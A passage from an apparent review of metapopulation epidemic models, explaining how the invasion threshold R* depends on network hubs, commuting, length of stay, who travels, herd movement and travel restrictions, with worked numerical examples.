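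Barthélemy and colleagues use percolation to reach nearly the same threshold for power-law networks. In a random network with unequal degrees, the infection can spread without limit if each link is open with a probability above ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩), which is one divided by the average number of onward links. Their critical movement rate differs from Colizza and Vespignani's by a factor of R0/⟨k⟩, which they call inessential. The ⟨k⟩ appears because they count movement per link. The R0 appears because they take the chance that a single carrier starts an outbreak to be 1 − 1/R0, instead of using the approximation R0 − 1. At R0 = 3, this choice triples the critical traffic.

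Both derivations assume that a patch's number of links is unrelated to how many its neighbours have. Barthélemy and colleagues also work out a case where this is false, a tree in which patches with k₁ links border only patches with k₂. The critical probability is then 1/√[(k₁ − 1)(k₂ − 1)]. If hubs with 100 links border only small towns, and each town lies between two hubs, the infection needs each link to be open with a probability of about 10% to spread. The formula based only on the number of links gives 2%, because it allows for many links from hub to hub, which this network lacks. It would put the critical traffic about five times too low.

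In the airline network, the error may be in the opposite direction. *Dynamical Phenomena on Complex Networks* finds that hubs have neighbours of all sizes but send more of their traffic to busy airports. An infection can therefore circulate among the hubs more easily than if traffic were spread evenly. The exponent θ captures some of this effect, but only on average.

The formulas also treat all patches with the same number of links as alike, although an airport with 50 connections may serve a dense city or a holiday island. *The Scaling of Human Contacts in Reaction-Diffusion Processes on Heterogeneous Metapopulation Networks* (2014) relaxes this assumption by letting the number of contacts per person vary with patch size, so that R0 differs between hubs and small patches. An outbreak can then take off only in patches where R0 is above 1, and the formula for R* averages over a subset of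 degrees. *A New Perspective on Determining Disease Invasion and Population Persistence* (2024) finds that disease hotspots help an infection spread when they cluster in one corner of a network and hinder it when they are scattered. That result concerns the growth rate of an infection across the whole network, not R*, but it shows that the location of patches can matter, which a list of degrees leaves out.

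Other recent work on hubs mostly concerns the epidemic threshold, the lowest infection rate at which a disease can persist. *Epidemic Dynamics in Homes and Destinations under Recurrent Mobility Patterns* (2025) compares a network with hubs to a small-world network, where patches have similar numbers of links. More movement lowered the epidemic threshold faster in the network with hubs, but the difference became negligible in simulations with more patches, links and people. In *Balancing Mobility Behaviors to avoid Global epidemics from Local Outbreaks*, a little movement at first raised the epidemic threshold in a 50-patch network with hubs, perhaps because travel takes people out of the most crowded patches. *Resilience patterns in higher-order meta-population networks* (2024) adds infection within groups as well as between pairs of people, and simulates it on a network based on Cali, Colombia.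 The epidemic threshold again depends on movement and network structure. These results don't contradict the effect of hubs on R*, because an infection that can persist may still be unable to invade new patches.

### Links that come and go

A map of all the links used in a year can show hubs that do not exist on any single day. Liu, Baronchelli and Perra (2012), in *Contagion dynamics in time-varying metapopulation networks*, give each patch its own activity rate a, the probability that it becomes active in a time step. An active patch links to m random others, and all links disappear at the end of the step. Very active patches collect many partners over time but typically have only about m at once. For m = 1, the critical movement rate is

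p = μ/[(R0 − 1)α] × 1/(φ₁ + √(φ₂N))

where φ₁ is the average over all patches of activity times population, and φ₂ is the same average with activity squared. The number of links that a patch accumulates does not appear. Unequal activity still lowers the threshold, much as unequal degree does in a fixed network.

The formula matched simulations of 100,000 patches at R0 = 1.1. With 10,000 patches and m = 3, the critical movement rate was almost two orders of magnitude higher in the changing network than in a fixed network containing every link from 50 time steps.

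Much of that gap probably comes from a difference in the number of journeys. With the activity rates in that simulation, an average patch has a link in only about 2% of time steps, and nobody can leave it the rest of the time. In the fixed network, most patches always have links, so the same p produces far more travel. A comparison with equal numbers of journeys would better isolate the effect of timing.

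Whether the timing of links matters depends on how quickly they change compared with how quickly the infection spreads. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues note that a fixed map can be a good approximation when the infection is much slower than the changes in the network, because it then has time to spread along most of the links. A fixed map also works if the links hardly change during an epidemic, as with most airline routes. The hardest cases are those in between, such as the trade in farm animals, where markets and slaughterhouses change trading partners while a disease is spreading.

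## How the kind of movement changes the threshold

The formulas so far describe people who move to another patch and do not return. This suits migration and the livestock trade. Infected animals that leave also shorten the outbreak in their old herd, which matters when herds are small. But most people who travel return home. An infected visitor who goes home in the evening has less time to infect people in the other patch than one who stays, but a healthy visitor can catch the infection there and take it home.

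### Commuters who go home

Balcan and Vespignani (2011), in *Phase transitions in contagion processes mediated by recurrent mobility patterns*, derive the invasion threshold for commuters. Each resident leaves home at a rate σ and returns at a rate 1/τ, so the average visit lasts τ. The numbers at home and away settle at the point where departures equal returns. In a patch with N residents, the number away at any moment is then

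A = N × στ/(1 + στ)

If one in 1,000 residents of a town of 10,000 leaves each day and stays away for a day, about ten are away at any moment.

Infection can reach a neighbouring patch in two ways. Infectious residents of the infected patch visit the neighbour, and healthy residents of the neighbour visit the infected patch, catch the infection and carry it home. Balcan and Vespignani therefore count the seeds as

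λ = α × (infected patch's residents in the neighbour + neighbour's residents in the infected patch)

where α is the attack rate and both groups are counted at a typical moment.

The infectious period 1/μ, which was a factor in the formula for one-way moves, does not appear here. To see why, suppose that n residents of the infected patch are in the neighbour at any moment. Over the whole outbreak, infectious visitors spend αn/μ days there. Each infects μR0 people a day, so they cause αnR0 new infections, and the infectious period cancels. Each new case starts an outbreak with probability 1 − 1/R0, so the expected number of outbreaks is αn(R0 − 1). The calculation for people who bring the infection home gives the same result, so the two routes contribute equally if the numbers of visitors are equal.

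For identical patches with k links each, the patch reproduction number near R0 = 1 is

R* = (R0 − 1) × 2αA × (k − 1)/k

With R0 = 1.2 and ten links, R* reaches 1 when about ten residents are away at any moment. The table gives this threshold in departures per day for an infectious period of three days, calculated with the approximate formulas.

| Kind of movement | Departures a day for R* = 1 |
|---|---|
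| One-way moves | 6.7 |
| Visits of one day | 10 |
| Visits of eight hours | 30 |

One permanent move therefore spreads as much infection as about four and a half commuting trips. Commuting can still matter more, because Balcan and Vespignani note that between major urban areas it is about ten times as common as other kinds of movement.

If the infectious period were ten days and R0 stayed the same, the critical number of one-way moves would fall to two a day, because each infected person would have more time to leave. The critical number of eight-hour visits would stay at 30, because an infectious commuter would make more visits but infect fewer people on each.

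### Commuting with hubs

Balcan and Vespignani also allow patches to differ in their number of links. They let population grow in proportion to links, and commuters choose large destinations more often. The result is

R* = 2N(R0 − 1)²στ/[R0²(1 + ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ + στ)] × F

F = {⟨k³⟩ − ⟨k²⟩ + √[(⟨k⁴⟩ − ⟨k³⟩)(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)]}/(⟨k⟩⟨k²⟩)

where N is now the average population and angle brackets are averages over patches, as before. F depends only on the network. It is 1.8 if every town has ten links, and about 59 in the earlier region where 1% of towns are hubs with 308 links and the rest have seven. Hubs therefore lower the critical value of στ about 36-fold. For one-way moves with equal traffic on every link, the same hubs lowered the threshold only 11-fold. They matter more here because commuters favour large destinations.

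### Why a visit can be too short

R* depends on σ and τ only through their product. If the length of visits is fixed, an outbreak can spread between patches only when the rate of leaving is above a minimum, σc. If the rate of leaving is fixed, visits must last longer than a minimum, τc. In the example with ten residents away at any moment, visits from a town of 10,000 must last at least a day if 0.1% of residents leave each day, about 2.4 hours if 1% leave, and about 14 minutes if 10% leave.

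Visits must last a minimum time for an outbreak to spread between patches, because a short visit gives the infection few chances to pass in either direction. With R0 = 1.2 and an infectious period of three days, an infectious commuter infects 0.13 people on average in eight hours. Someone who stops for a minute while driving through the neighbouring town infects almost nobody.

Longer visits help the infection spread only up to a point. Balcan and Vespignani warn that the formula for τc is no longer valid when visits last much longer than the infection, because they assume that people come and go many times during one infectious period. A visitor who stays for a month has usually recovered long before leaving, so the trip is effectively a one-way move, and extending it to two months hardly changes the risk.

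The formula agreed well with the boundary between local and wide spread in simulations across combinations of σ and τ. The simulations followed each commuter individually in networks of 10,000 patches, with an average of 10,000 people per patch. R0 was 1.25 and the infectious period was 15 days, long enough for the assumption about visits to hold.

*Balancing Mobility Behaviors to avoid Global epidemics from Local Outbreaks* covers the range between one-way moves and commuting in a single model. In each step, people travel with probability p, mix, and then return home with probability r. In simulations on 50 patches, the critical travel probability always rose with r, and it rose faster for infections with longer infectious periods. The paper estimates that the slope is proportional to 1/μ − 1, where 1/μ is the average infectious period in steps. If that period is ten days, a traveller who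 never goes home has on average ten infectious days elsewhere, while one who returns every evening has only one per trip. By this reasoning, same-day return raises the critical travel probability about tenfold. The exact thresholds are somewhat arbitrary because the paper sets them where outbreaks reached an average of 8% of patches, or four out of 50.

### American commuting data

Real commuting networks are less regular than those in these models, so Balcan and Vespignani repeated their simulations on the commuting flows between about 3,100 counties in the continental United States, taken from the 2000 census. They used each county's actual population, kept only flows of up to 125 miles and set the average visit to eight hours. Each run began with ten infectious people in Los Angeles County, with R0 = 1.25 and an infectious period of 3.6 days. They then multiplied every commuting rate by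 the same factor and simulated at least 1,000 outbreaks for each value of the factor.

The number of infected counties changed clearly at a critical value of the factor, from few below it to many above it. The threshold therefore does not depend on the theory's simplified networks. The test is weaker evidence about real epidemics, because it used real commuting data but simulated the infection and left out air travel.

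Modest cuts in commuting would probably not contain an infection with R0 = 1.25. For identical patches with ten links, the formula puts the threshold at only about seven residents away at any moment. Thousands of people commute out of many American counties, so the threshold should be far below current levels of commuting.

### Trips of different lengths

Commuters mostly stay for a working day, but other travellers stay for anything from a few hours to several months. Poletto, Tizzoni and Colizza (2012), in *Heterogeneous length of stay of hosts' movements and spatial epidemic spread*, let the average stay depend on the destination's number of links:

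τ(k) = τ₀ × k^χ/⟨k^χ⟩

Here τ₀ is the average length of stay over all destinations. People stay longer in well-connected places if χ is positive and in poorly connected ones if it is negative. If χ is zero, the length of stay is the same everywhere.

As before, the traffic between patches with k and k′ links is w0(kk′)^θ travellers a day. As long as only a small share of residents is away at any moment, the result simplifies to

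R* = [2(R0 − 1)²/R0²] × [w0τ₀/(⟨k⟩⟨k^χ⟩)] × {⟨(k − 1)k^(1+2θ+χ)⟩ + √[⟨(k − 1)k^(1+2θ+2χ)⟩ × ⟨(k − 1)k^(1+2θ)⟩]}

When χ = 0, this is the earlier formula for known route traffic, with twice the length of stay in place of the infectious period. The factor of two appears because commuters carry infection in both directions.

A positive χ raises R* because travellers spend more time in the patches that can pass the infection on to many others, and a negative χ lowers it. The table shows the size of the effect in the region with 1% hubs, with equal traffic on every link and an average stay of eight hours across destinations. The last column compares R* with its value in a region where every town has ten links.

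| χ | Stay in an ordinary town | Stay in a hub | R* relative to equal towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8.1 hours | 1.2 hours | 2.4 times |
| 0 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 11 times |
| 0.5 | 7.6 hours | 50 hours | 67 times |

Part of this effect comes from how Poletto and colleagues set up the comparison. They hold the average stay per destination constant, but about 31% of trips in this region go to hubs, so the average trip lasts 2.6 times as long with χ = 0.5 as with χ = 0. The extra time alone would raise R* 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 2.4 comes from where travellers spend that time.

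In a network of 10,000 patches with an average of three links, Poletto and colleagues found that raising χ from −1 to 1 changed the critical R0 by about 30%. With strongly negative χ, the network with hubs was no easier to invade than one without them, and for some parameters it was harder. In their simulations, the infection first reached other patches mainly through hubs when χ was positive and through less connected patches when it was negative.

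They also shortened the infectious period from 500 time steps to four, which broke the assumption that visits are much shorter than the infection. The critical R0 changed by only about 10%, and the effect of χ remained. This is good evidence that the result holds for air travel, where a trip can last as long as a bout of influenza.

The real sign of χ is unclear. People may stay longer in large cities, which have more jobs and attractions, or in remote places, which take too long to reach for a short visit. Poletto and colleagues had statistics showing that lengths of stay vary widely and depend on location, but no data detailed enough to establish the form of the relationship.

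### Who travels

The formulas so far also assume that everyone travels equally often and has equally many contacts. Neither was true during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. Adults brought most of the imported cases into new countries, while children accounted for much of the local spread, often in schools. Children and young people, up to an age limit of about 18 to 21, made up an average of 7% of travellers in airport surveys that counted them separately.

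Apolloni, Poletto and Colizza (2013), in *Age-specific contacts and travel patterns in the spatial spread of 2009 H1N1*, extend the theory to these two groups. Let r be the share of travellers who are children, z_c and z_a the attack rates among children and adults, and e_c and e_a the chances that one infectious child or adult starts an outbreak on arrival. Then

R* = [r × e_c × z_c + (1 − r) × e_a × z_a] × (w0/μ) × (⟨k^(2+2θ)⟩ − ⟨k^(1+2θ)⟩)/⟨k⟩

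The term in brackets is the average traveller's chance of having caught the infection multiplied by the chance of starting an outbreak with it. In a uniformly mixing population, it equals α(1 − 1/R0). The rest of the formula still describes traffic and the network.

Apolloni and colleagues took contact patterns for eight European countries from diary surveys and those for Mexico from studies of the early outbreak there. The upper part of the table shows their parameters, with the mixing parameter converted into the share of a child's contacts that are with adults. The lower part shows results from their equations with R0 = 1.2 for both populations and children making up 7% of travellers.

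| | Europe (average) | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Children as a share of the population | 20% | 32% |
| Adult's contacts relative to a child's | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Share of a child's contacts that are with adults | 49% | 20% |
| Attack rate, children | 37% | 33% |
| Attack rate, adults | 28% | 6% |
| Chance that one infectious child starts an outbreak | 20% | 17% |
| Chance that one infectious adult starts an outbreak | 15% | 3% |
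| R* relative to uniform mixing | 0.86 | 0.11 |

The same R0 thus gives very different values of R*. In Mexico the infection circulates mainly among children, who rarely fly. Few adults catch it, and an infectious adult infects fewer than 0.5 others on average, so adult travellers seldom carry the infection and seldom start outbreaks when they do. In this calculation the 7% of travellers who are children account for about two-thirds of Mexico's R*, compared with 11% of Europe's. The 7% comes from airports outside Mexico, so the Mexican figure is only a rough guide.

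When only adults travel, more mixing between children and adults also raises R*, because more adults catch the infection that spreads among children. Apolloni and colleagues find that R* is even more sensitive to the number of contacts adults have, and suggest measures such as working from home. Existing immunity lowers R* more in Europe than in Mexico, because Europe has more people over 60, about a third of whom already had some immunity to the 2009 virus.

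A comparison of the model with events in the summer of 2009 assumed an infectious period of 2.5 days. British contact surveys implied that school holidays reduced the reproduction number from 1.4–1.6 to about 1.05. At 1.05, a single infectious adult starts an outbreak in only 1% to 3.5% of cases, and the European countries lay close to the invasion threshold, with some plausible combinations of contact patterns below it. At 1.4, the value used for a country with schools still open, R* was well above 1. These results match the lack of sustained transmission in continental Europe that summer and the large outbreak in the United Kingdom, where the virus arrived during term. Halving air traffic, as happened on routes to and from Mexico, would not have brought R* below 1 in the model.

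The match is weak evidence for the model, because the result near the threshold depends on the assumed airline network. Apolloni and colleagues found that R* is about ten times higher if the share of airports with k links falls as k^(−2) than if it falls as k^(−3). A year later, they used an exponent of 2.3 in a more general model, and the virus could spread between patches in Germany, the Netherlands and Poland even at R0 = 1.05. The model also leaves out humidity and the number of travellers from Mexico and the United States, both of which differed between countries.

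The more general model applies to any two groups with different numbers of contacts, such as patients and staff in hospitals. In one example, R* was about 50% higher if only the more social group travelled than if only the less social group did. If the more social group does all the travelling, R* is highest at an intermediate level of mixing between the groups. With too little mixing, travellers catch fewer infections from the rest of the population, and with too much, they have more of their contacts with people who pass the infection on less.

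Apolloni and colleagues checked the theory with simulations of 10,000 patches in which only the less social group travelled, and the simulated threshold agreed well with the equations. But every patch had the same mix of groups and the same contact patterns, so the check does not cover regions where these vary from place to place.

### When more movement hinders an epidemic

In all the models above, more trips raise R*. In some commuting models, more trips can instead raise the epidemic threshold, which makes it harder for an infection to persist.

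Gómez-Gardeñes, Soriano-Paños and Arenas published the best-known of these models in 2018, and Valgañón, Soriano-Paños and colleagues restate it in *Contagion-diffusion processes with recurrent mobility patterns of distinguishable agents* (2022). Each day a resident travels with probability p to a destination drawn from commuting data, mixes with everyone there, returns home and mixes with the household. People in crowded places have more contacts. The infection is SIS, so people can catch it again after recovering.

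The epidemic threshold is the point at which the reproduction number for the whole system equals 1. This number accounts for every way residents of two patches can meet: at home, when one visits the other's patch, or when both visit a third.

A simplified example without household contacts shows how movement can lower that reproduction number. Suppose a region has four districts of equal area, one with 15,000 residents and three with 5,000 each. An infected person who stays in the crowded district infects 1.5 others on average, and one who stays in any other district infects 0.5. If nobody travels, the infection can persist in the crowded district. If everyone instead spends each day in a randomly chosen district, all four are equally crowded. Even with the average number of contacts per person unchanged, as the model assumes, each infected person now infects one other on average, and the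 infection can barely sustain itself.

Movement helps here only because it spreads people out. Commuting that concentrates people in a busy centre can have the opposite effect. Valgañón and colleagues also show that models overestimate the threshold if they let each commuter pick a new destination every day, whereas most real commuters return to the same one.

R* measures spread between patches. In the example without travel, the whole-system reproduction number is 1.5, but R* is zero because the infection cannot leave the crowded district. A little travel hardly changes how crowded the districts are, but it raises R*. The formulas for R* in this section hold R0 fixed, so they leave out any effect of travel on crowding.

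Simulations in *Balancing Mobility Behaviors to avoid Global epidemics from Local Outbreaks* combine the two effects. The simulated infection was twice as transmissible as it needed to be to persist without travel. As the travel probability rose from zero, the infection reached more patches, as the theory of R* predicts. At much higher travel probabilities it reached fewer, because movement had thinned out the crowded patches, and at still higher probabilities the outbreak did not spread at all. When half of those away returned home in each step, the infection reached similar shares of patches at travel probabilities of 1% and 20%. At 1%, large outbreaks occurred in one patch after another, while at 20% the outbreaks were small and nearly simultaneous, and the patches behaved more like one mixed population.

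## How long a patch stays infected, and why faster movement can reduce spread

Movement can also limit an infection by removing its carriers from a patch. An infected cow sold to another farm no longer infects the herd she left, and if she leaves early enough, no outbreak starts in that herd. In most of the cases so far, the infection could instead fail to spread because the local outbreak ended before any carrier left. Both effects depend on how long a patch stays infected compared with how soon its carriers leave.

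### A race between recovery and departure

Cross, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005) found in *Duelling timescales of host mixing and disease spread determine invasion of disease* that a chronic infection is more likely to invade a divided population than an acute one with the same R0. The chronic infection lasts longer in each group, so its hosts have more time to move between groups.

Suppose two infections both have an R0 of 1.5, but people stay infectious for three days with one and 30 days with the other. Both infect the same share of a town, but the longer infection spreads about ten times more slowly. If residents move away once every 300 days on average, about 1% of people with the shorter infection leave while infectious, compared with 9% of those with the longer one. For identical towns with ten links each, the critical traffic under the SIR formula is 1.7 departures a day for the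 shorter infection and 0.17 for the longer one. The same region can therefore behave like one mixed population for a chronic infection and like many separate populations for an acute one. Cross and colleagues conclude that neither the host's movement nor the disease alone determines the chance of a pandemic, and that R* predicts invasion better than R0 does.

According to *Utility of R0 as a predictor of disease invasion in structured populations* (2007), a pathogen must spread well within a group and last there long enough for hosts to move. The infectious period, the group's size and the supply of new susceptible hosts therefore matter as much as the local transmission rate.

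All of these factors enter a simple product. If every carrier who leaves arrives in a different uninfected patch, then

R* = (average number of infections in a patch after one carrier arrives) × (chance that an infected individual leaves before recovering)

The first factor averages over all arrivals, including those that infect nobody, so the formula doesn't need a separate establishment probability. This formula counts every patch that receives a carrier, whereas the earlier formulas counted only patches that had an outbreak. In large patches with little movement, the two methods give nearly the same R*.

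### When the infection hardly ever dies out locally

In an SIR model, a closed herd of 50 animals can have at most 50 infections. An SIS model has no such limit, and an SIS infection that never died out locally would have no global invasion threshold, because any movement would eventually carry it to other patches.

In a finite herd, an SIS infection does eventually die out by chance, so a threshold returns. For a herd of N animals, the average number of infections after one carrier arrives is

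Σ r^(i−1) × (N − 1)!/[(N − i)! × N^(i−1)], summed from i = 1 to N

where r = R0/(1 + m), and m is the average number of times an animal moves in one infectious period. The formula assumes that a susceptible animal replaces each one that leaves. The first term, 1, is the arriving carrier itself, and the others are the infections that follow. The table uses R0 = 2.

| Herd size | SIS infections per arrival, without movement | Most possible SIR infections | SIS threshold (moves per animal per infectious period) |
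|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 267 | 20 | 0.0039 |
| 50 | 139,000 | 50 | 0.000007 |
| 100 | 3 billion | 100 | 0.0000000003 |

The difference between SIR and SIS infections is modest in a herd of ten and much larger in a herd of 50. If the infectious period is a month, R* can reach 1 for an SIR infection only if at least about one animal leaves a herd of 50 each month, compared with about one every 230 years for an SIS infection.

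Such a low threshold has little practical meaning, because R* includes every newly infected patch, however long the infection takes to reach it. If an infection would take centuries to reach the next farm, a vet will treat it, or the farm will change owners or close, before then. For SIS infections in large patches, the speed of spread is therefore a more useful measure than the threshold.

### Treating a whole herd as one case

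In *Complex responses to movement-based disease control* (2017), Prentice, Marion and colleagues calculate R* for herds that trade animals. They start from the next-generation matrix, a standard tool for diseases with several kinds of infected individual. Each entry is the average number of new cases of one kind that a single case of another kind causes. R0 is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, the factor by which cases multiply per generation once the mix of kinds has settled.

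Prentice and colleagues apply the same method with herds in place of individuals. The state of a herd is the number of infected animals in it. A new infection raises this number by one, while a recovery, a death or a departure lowers it by one. From these rates they calculate how long a herd spends on average in each state before the infection disappears, starting with a single infected animal. They then multiply the time in each state by the rate at which infected animals leave a herd in that state, and add up the results. Since every newly infected herd starts with one infected animal, the matrix reduces to a single number:

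R* = κ × N × P × T

κ is the movement rate per animal, N is the herd size, T is the average time the infection lasts in a herd, and P is the average share of animals infected during that time. Infected animals leave at rate κNP, so the formula multiplies a rate by a duration, T, as R0 = β/μ does. For the SIS model, it gives the same result as the product of infections and departures above.

The matrix grows quickly if there are several kinds of infected animal. Some cattle, called supershedders, pass on far more bacteria than others, so a herd's outbreak may depend on whether a supershedder or an ordinary case started it. With these two kinds, a herd of 50 has 1,325 possible infected states, but the final matrix has only four entries, one for each pairing of the kind that started the outbreak with the kind that leaves. Each entry can be estimated by simulating a single herd many times and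 counting the infected animals that leave.

### Why R* peaks at intermediate movement

The household models had no equivalent of an infected animal leaving its group for good. More generally, *Asymmetric host movement reshapes local disease dynamics in metapopulations* notes that most metapopulation models link patches through transmission and leave out the movement of hosts, including immune ones. Prentice and colleagues include this movement, and their R* no longer rises steadily as movement increases.

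The table shows this for an SIS infection with R0 = 2 in herds of ten, calculated from the formula above.

| Moves per animal per infectious period | Chance that an infected animal leaves before recovering | Average infections in the herd | R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 25.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 21.9 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 18.2 | 1.66 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 10.2 | 2.36 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.7 | 1.83 |
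| 10 | 91% | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.02 | 1.01 |

At low movement rates, an infected herd has many infections, but few infected animals leave. At high rates, nearly every infected animal leaves, but the first one usually leaves before infecting any others. In the limit of fast movement, a single infected animal passes from herd to herd, and each herd it visits produces exactly one more infected herd, so R* tends to 1. If infected animals could spread the disease to other herds without leaving their own, R* would keep rising with the rate of spread between herds.

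Prentice and colleagues find that a higher R0 raises the peak and shifts it to lower movement rates. Larger herds raise the peak roughly exponentially but hardly change the movement rate at which it occurs.

Infection can still spread easily when R* falls towards 1. At 100 moves per infectious period, the herds behave like one large population in which each infected animal infects two others, and a single case starts a wide epidemic nearly half the time. Each infected herd infects barely more than one other, but it does so almost immediately. In simulations by Prentice and colleagues without disease control, the share of infected herds rose towards 100% as movement increased. R* is therefore a poor guide to how severe an epidemic will be when movement rates differ, but it does show whether the infection can spread at all and how much control would stop it.

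These models also assume that hosts move instantly between patches. *Infections on the move* points out that hosts can recover during a journey, so an infection may stay mostly within resident locations even when the network is highly connected. If journeys last as long on average as infections, and both durations follow the same kind of distribution as the infectious periods above, half of the carriers recover before they arrive.

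### Controls that work better when animals move more

Farmers often test or quarantine animals when they move between farms. If these controls intercept a share c of infectious animals, only the remaining 1 − c carry the infection to a new herd. R* then falls to (1 − c) × R*, and the infection can spread only if this is above 1. To stop the spread, the controls must intercept at least 1 − 1/R* of infectious animals.

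The required share is highest at the peak of R*. At very high movement rates, R* is close to 1 and a small share is enough. Prentice and colleagues call the intermediate range of movement rates where the infection survives the controls an "island" of persistence. For herds of ten with R0 = 2, the islands are as follows.

| Share of infectious animals intercepted | Movement rates at which the infection can spread (moves per infectious period) |
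|---|---|
| None | Above 0.047 |
| 20% | 0.064 to 3.4 |
| 50% | 0.15 to 0.78 |
| 58% or more | None |

Suppose farmers intercept 20% of infectious animals and animals move five times per infectious period on average. R* is then about 0.94, and the infection dies out. If the farmers reduce movement by 80%, to one move per infectious period, R* rises to about 1.5 and the infection can spread between herds again. They would have to reduce movement by nearly 99%, rather than 80%, to bring R* back below 1.

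Frequent movement helps because each animal is tested more often. If each test detects 20% of infections, an infectious animal that moves five times has about a one-in-three chance of passing all five tests. This assumes that the tests are independent. If a test always misses the same animals, such as those in an early stage of the disease, repeating it adds much less, and controls may fail even at high movement rates.

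### Four cattle diseases

Prentice and colleagues simulated four cattle infections that differ in how long they last. Bovine viral diarrhoea virus progresses quickly, while Johne's disease, a bacterial infection of the gut, progresses slowly and can persist in a herd for a long time. The other two were bovine herpes virus and *E. coli* O157, a bacterium that also infects people. They measured R* by introducing one infected animal into a herd and counting the infected animals that left. They then simulated 100 herds of 50 animals, at movement rates from 0.0001 to 100 moves per animal per year, to see what share became infected. Cattle typically move one to four times in a life of about three years, so the realistic rate is around one move a year.

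At that rate, R* was above 1 for all four diseases. R* peaked at low movement rates for Johne's disease, at high ones for bovine viral diarrhoea, and in between for the other two. Bovine herpes had two peaks because it has two kinds of infected animal. The peaks differ because R* depends on how fast animals move relative to how fast they recover. In the example with herds of ten, R* peaks at about 0.33 moves per infectious period. That is between eight and nine moves a year if animals are infectious for two weeks, but one move every six years if they are infectious for two years.

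At high movement rates, intercepting 20% of infected animals was enough to control all four diseases, but at low rates even intensive controls failed to stop Johne's disease. Restricting the cattle trade to reduce *E. coli* O157 could therefore make Johne's disease harder to control at the point of movement, while more trade would increase *E. coli* O157 but make Johne's disease easier to control there. Prentice and colleagues conclude that movement controls alone can be enough for some pathogens at current rates, but that Johne's disease probably also needs measures within herds.

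Prentice and colleagues find that a modest R0 can go with an R* that is orders of magnitude larger. If R* is 100, movement controls must intercept 99% of infected animals to bring it down to 1, while a fairly small reduction in transmission within the herd may shorten local outbreaks enough to achieve the same result. Their simulated R* for Johne's disease was only a lower bound, because some outbreaks lasted so long that they had to cut the simulations short.

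The four models were chosen to show a range of behaviour, not to make predictions. In them, every animal was equally likely to move to any other herd, whereas real cattle pass through markets and dealers, and the trade mostly runs in particular directions. The conflict between controlling one disease and another probably doesn't depend on these simplifications, because it requires only that the diseases spread most at different movement rates. The movement rate at which a given herd would face this conflict is much less certain.

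### Herds that differ

Hubs lowered the invasion threshold in the earlier models, while Prentice and colleagues report that R* falls when herds differ more in their movement rates, but the two results are compatible. In their model, the overall R* is an average of the values for each kind of herd, weighted by how many animals each kind trades. This average cannot exceed the largest of those values, so the overall R* is highest when every herd moves animals at the rate that gives the largest value.

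Well below that rate, unequal movement helps an infection spread instead of hindering it. In the example with herds of ten, R* is 1.04 if every animal moves 0.05 times per infectious period. If 90% of herds instead have a rate of 0.01 and the other 10% have a rate of 0.41, the average is still 0.05, but R* rises to almost 2, because the busy herds receive most of the traded animals and pass on most of the infection. Hubs therefore help an infection spread when most patches have too little movement to sustain it.

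Differences in herd size raise R*, since an infection lasts disproportionately longer in large herds. Differences in infectiousness between animals lower R* when R0 stays the same. If a few supershedders cause most of the transmission, most herd infections begin with an animal that infects few others, and the outbreak often dies out. A supershedder that arrives in a small herd may run out of susceptible animals to infect.

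### Invading is not the same as persisting

An infection can invade a set of patches and then die out, or it can start in every patch at once and persist for a long time. Even when R* is high, a single case may not lead to an invasion. At R0 = 2, one infected animal fails to start a lasting epidemic at least half the time, whatever the movement rate.

Shared neighbours also make spread harder, as they did on the square grid. *The dynamics of disease in a metapopulation* finds that when infected patches cluster, an infection may fail to spread even though R* is above 1. The effect was weaker for diseases that travel with their hosts than for those that spread independently, such as airborne viruses. The paper's conjecture that no disease can persist with R* below 1 remains unproven.

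In a short simulation, slow decline can also look like persistence. In one of the bovine herpes simulations with controls, R* was slightly below 1 near the typical movement rate, yet some herds were still infected at the end. Prentice and colleagues note that the disease might have died out if the simulation had run longer.

Jesse, Ezanno and colleagues (2008), in *A fully coupled, mechanistic model for infectious disease dynamics in a metapopulation*, measured how long an infection lasted after a single case. They simulated an SIR infection in 100 patches of about ten animals, with births and deaths, an infectious period of about 20 weeks and an R0 of about 20. The infection never persisted in a single patch. As movement increased, the median duration of the epidemic rose to a peak, fell, and then rose again. It was 315 weeks, or about six years, at three different movement rates:

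| Chance that an animal moves in a given week | Patches infected at least once | Typical course |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 21 | The infection dies out at once or causes one slow epidemic |
| 1.2% | 91 | One epidemic that reaches most patches |
| 4.6% | 100 | One epidemic, or several in succession |

At the lowest of these rates, an infected animal has about a one-in-ten chance of moving before it recovers, so a patch of ten exports about one case and R* is close to 1. Just above this rate, the infection reaches the patches one after another, and the whole epidemic lasts a long time. With more movement, the patches have outbreaks and run out of susceptible animals at nearly the same time, so the epidemic ends sooner. At still higher rates, an infected animal visits several patches and can reach the few newborns that are still susceptible, so the infection may persist for more than ten years.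 This second rise in duration disappeared when Jesse and colleagues set births and deaths to zero.

In some earlier models, more movement always helped an infection persist. Those models started with every patch already infected at a steady level, and persistence was measured as the time until the infection died out. But an infection that starts from one case may fail early, and if it doesn't, the first epidemic uses up the susceptible animals.

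In these simulations, halving movement from 1.2% to 0.6% a week cut the number of infected patches from 91 to 21, but the median epidemic lasted just as long. For health authorities, limiting the number of infected farms and shortening an epidemic are therefore separate goals.

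## What travel restrictions achieve

A government may restrict travel to stop an infection from spreading between places, or only to delay its arrival. To prevent wide spread, it has to bring R* below 1. Any cut in travel delays arrival, but not by much unless the cut is nearly complete.

### How much travel has to stop

In the simplified formulas, R* is proportional to the number of travellers, so the rule for intercepting infected animals also applies to travel. Stopping a share c of all trips prevents wide spread if

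c > 1 − 1/R*

To keep an outbreak local, travel must fall by 50% if R* is 2, by 95% if R* is 20, and by 99% if R* is 100. These figures assume that carriers mostly infect others in their home patch, which is true in cities but not in small herds with frequent trade.

The proportionality also fails when traffic is heavy, because a patch can infect each neighbour only once. With ten links per patch, the full formula never gives an R* above 9, so the rule would suggest that an 89% cut is always enough. But at R0 = 2 and with a three-day infectious period, the threshold is about one departure a day. A town with 100 departures a day has an R* of almost exactly 9 and needs a 99% cut. The reliable version of the rule compares actual traffic with critical traffic:

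c > 1 − (critical traffic)/(actual traffic)

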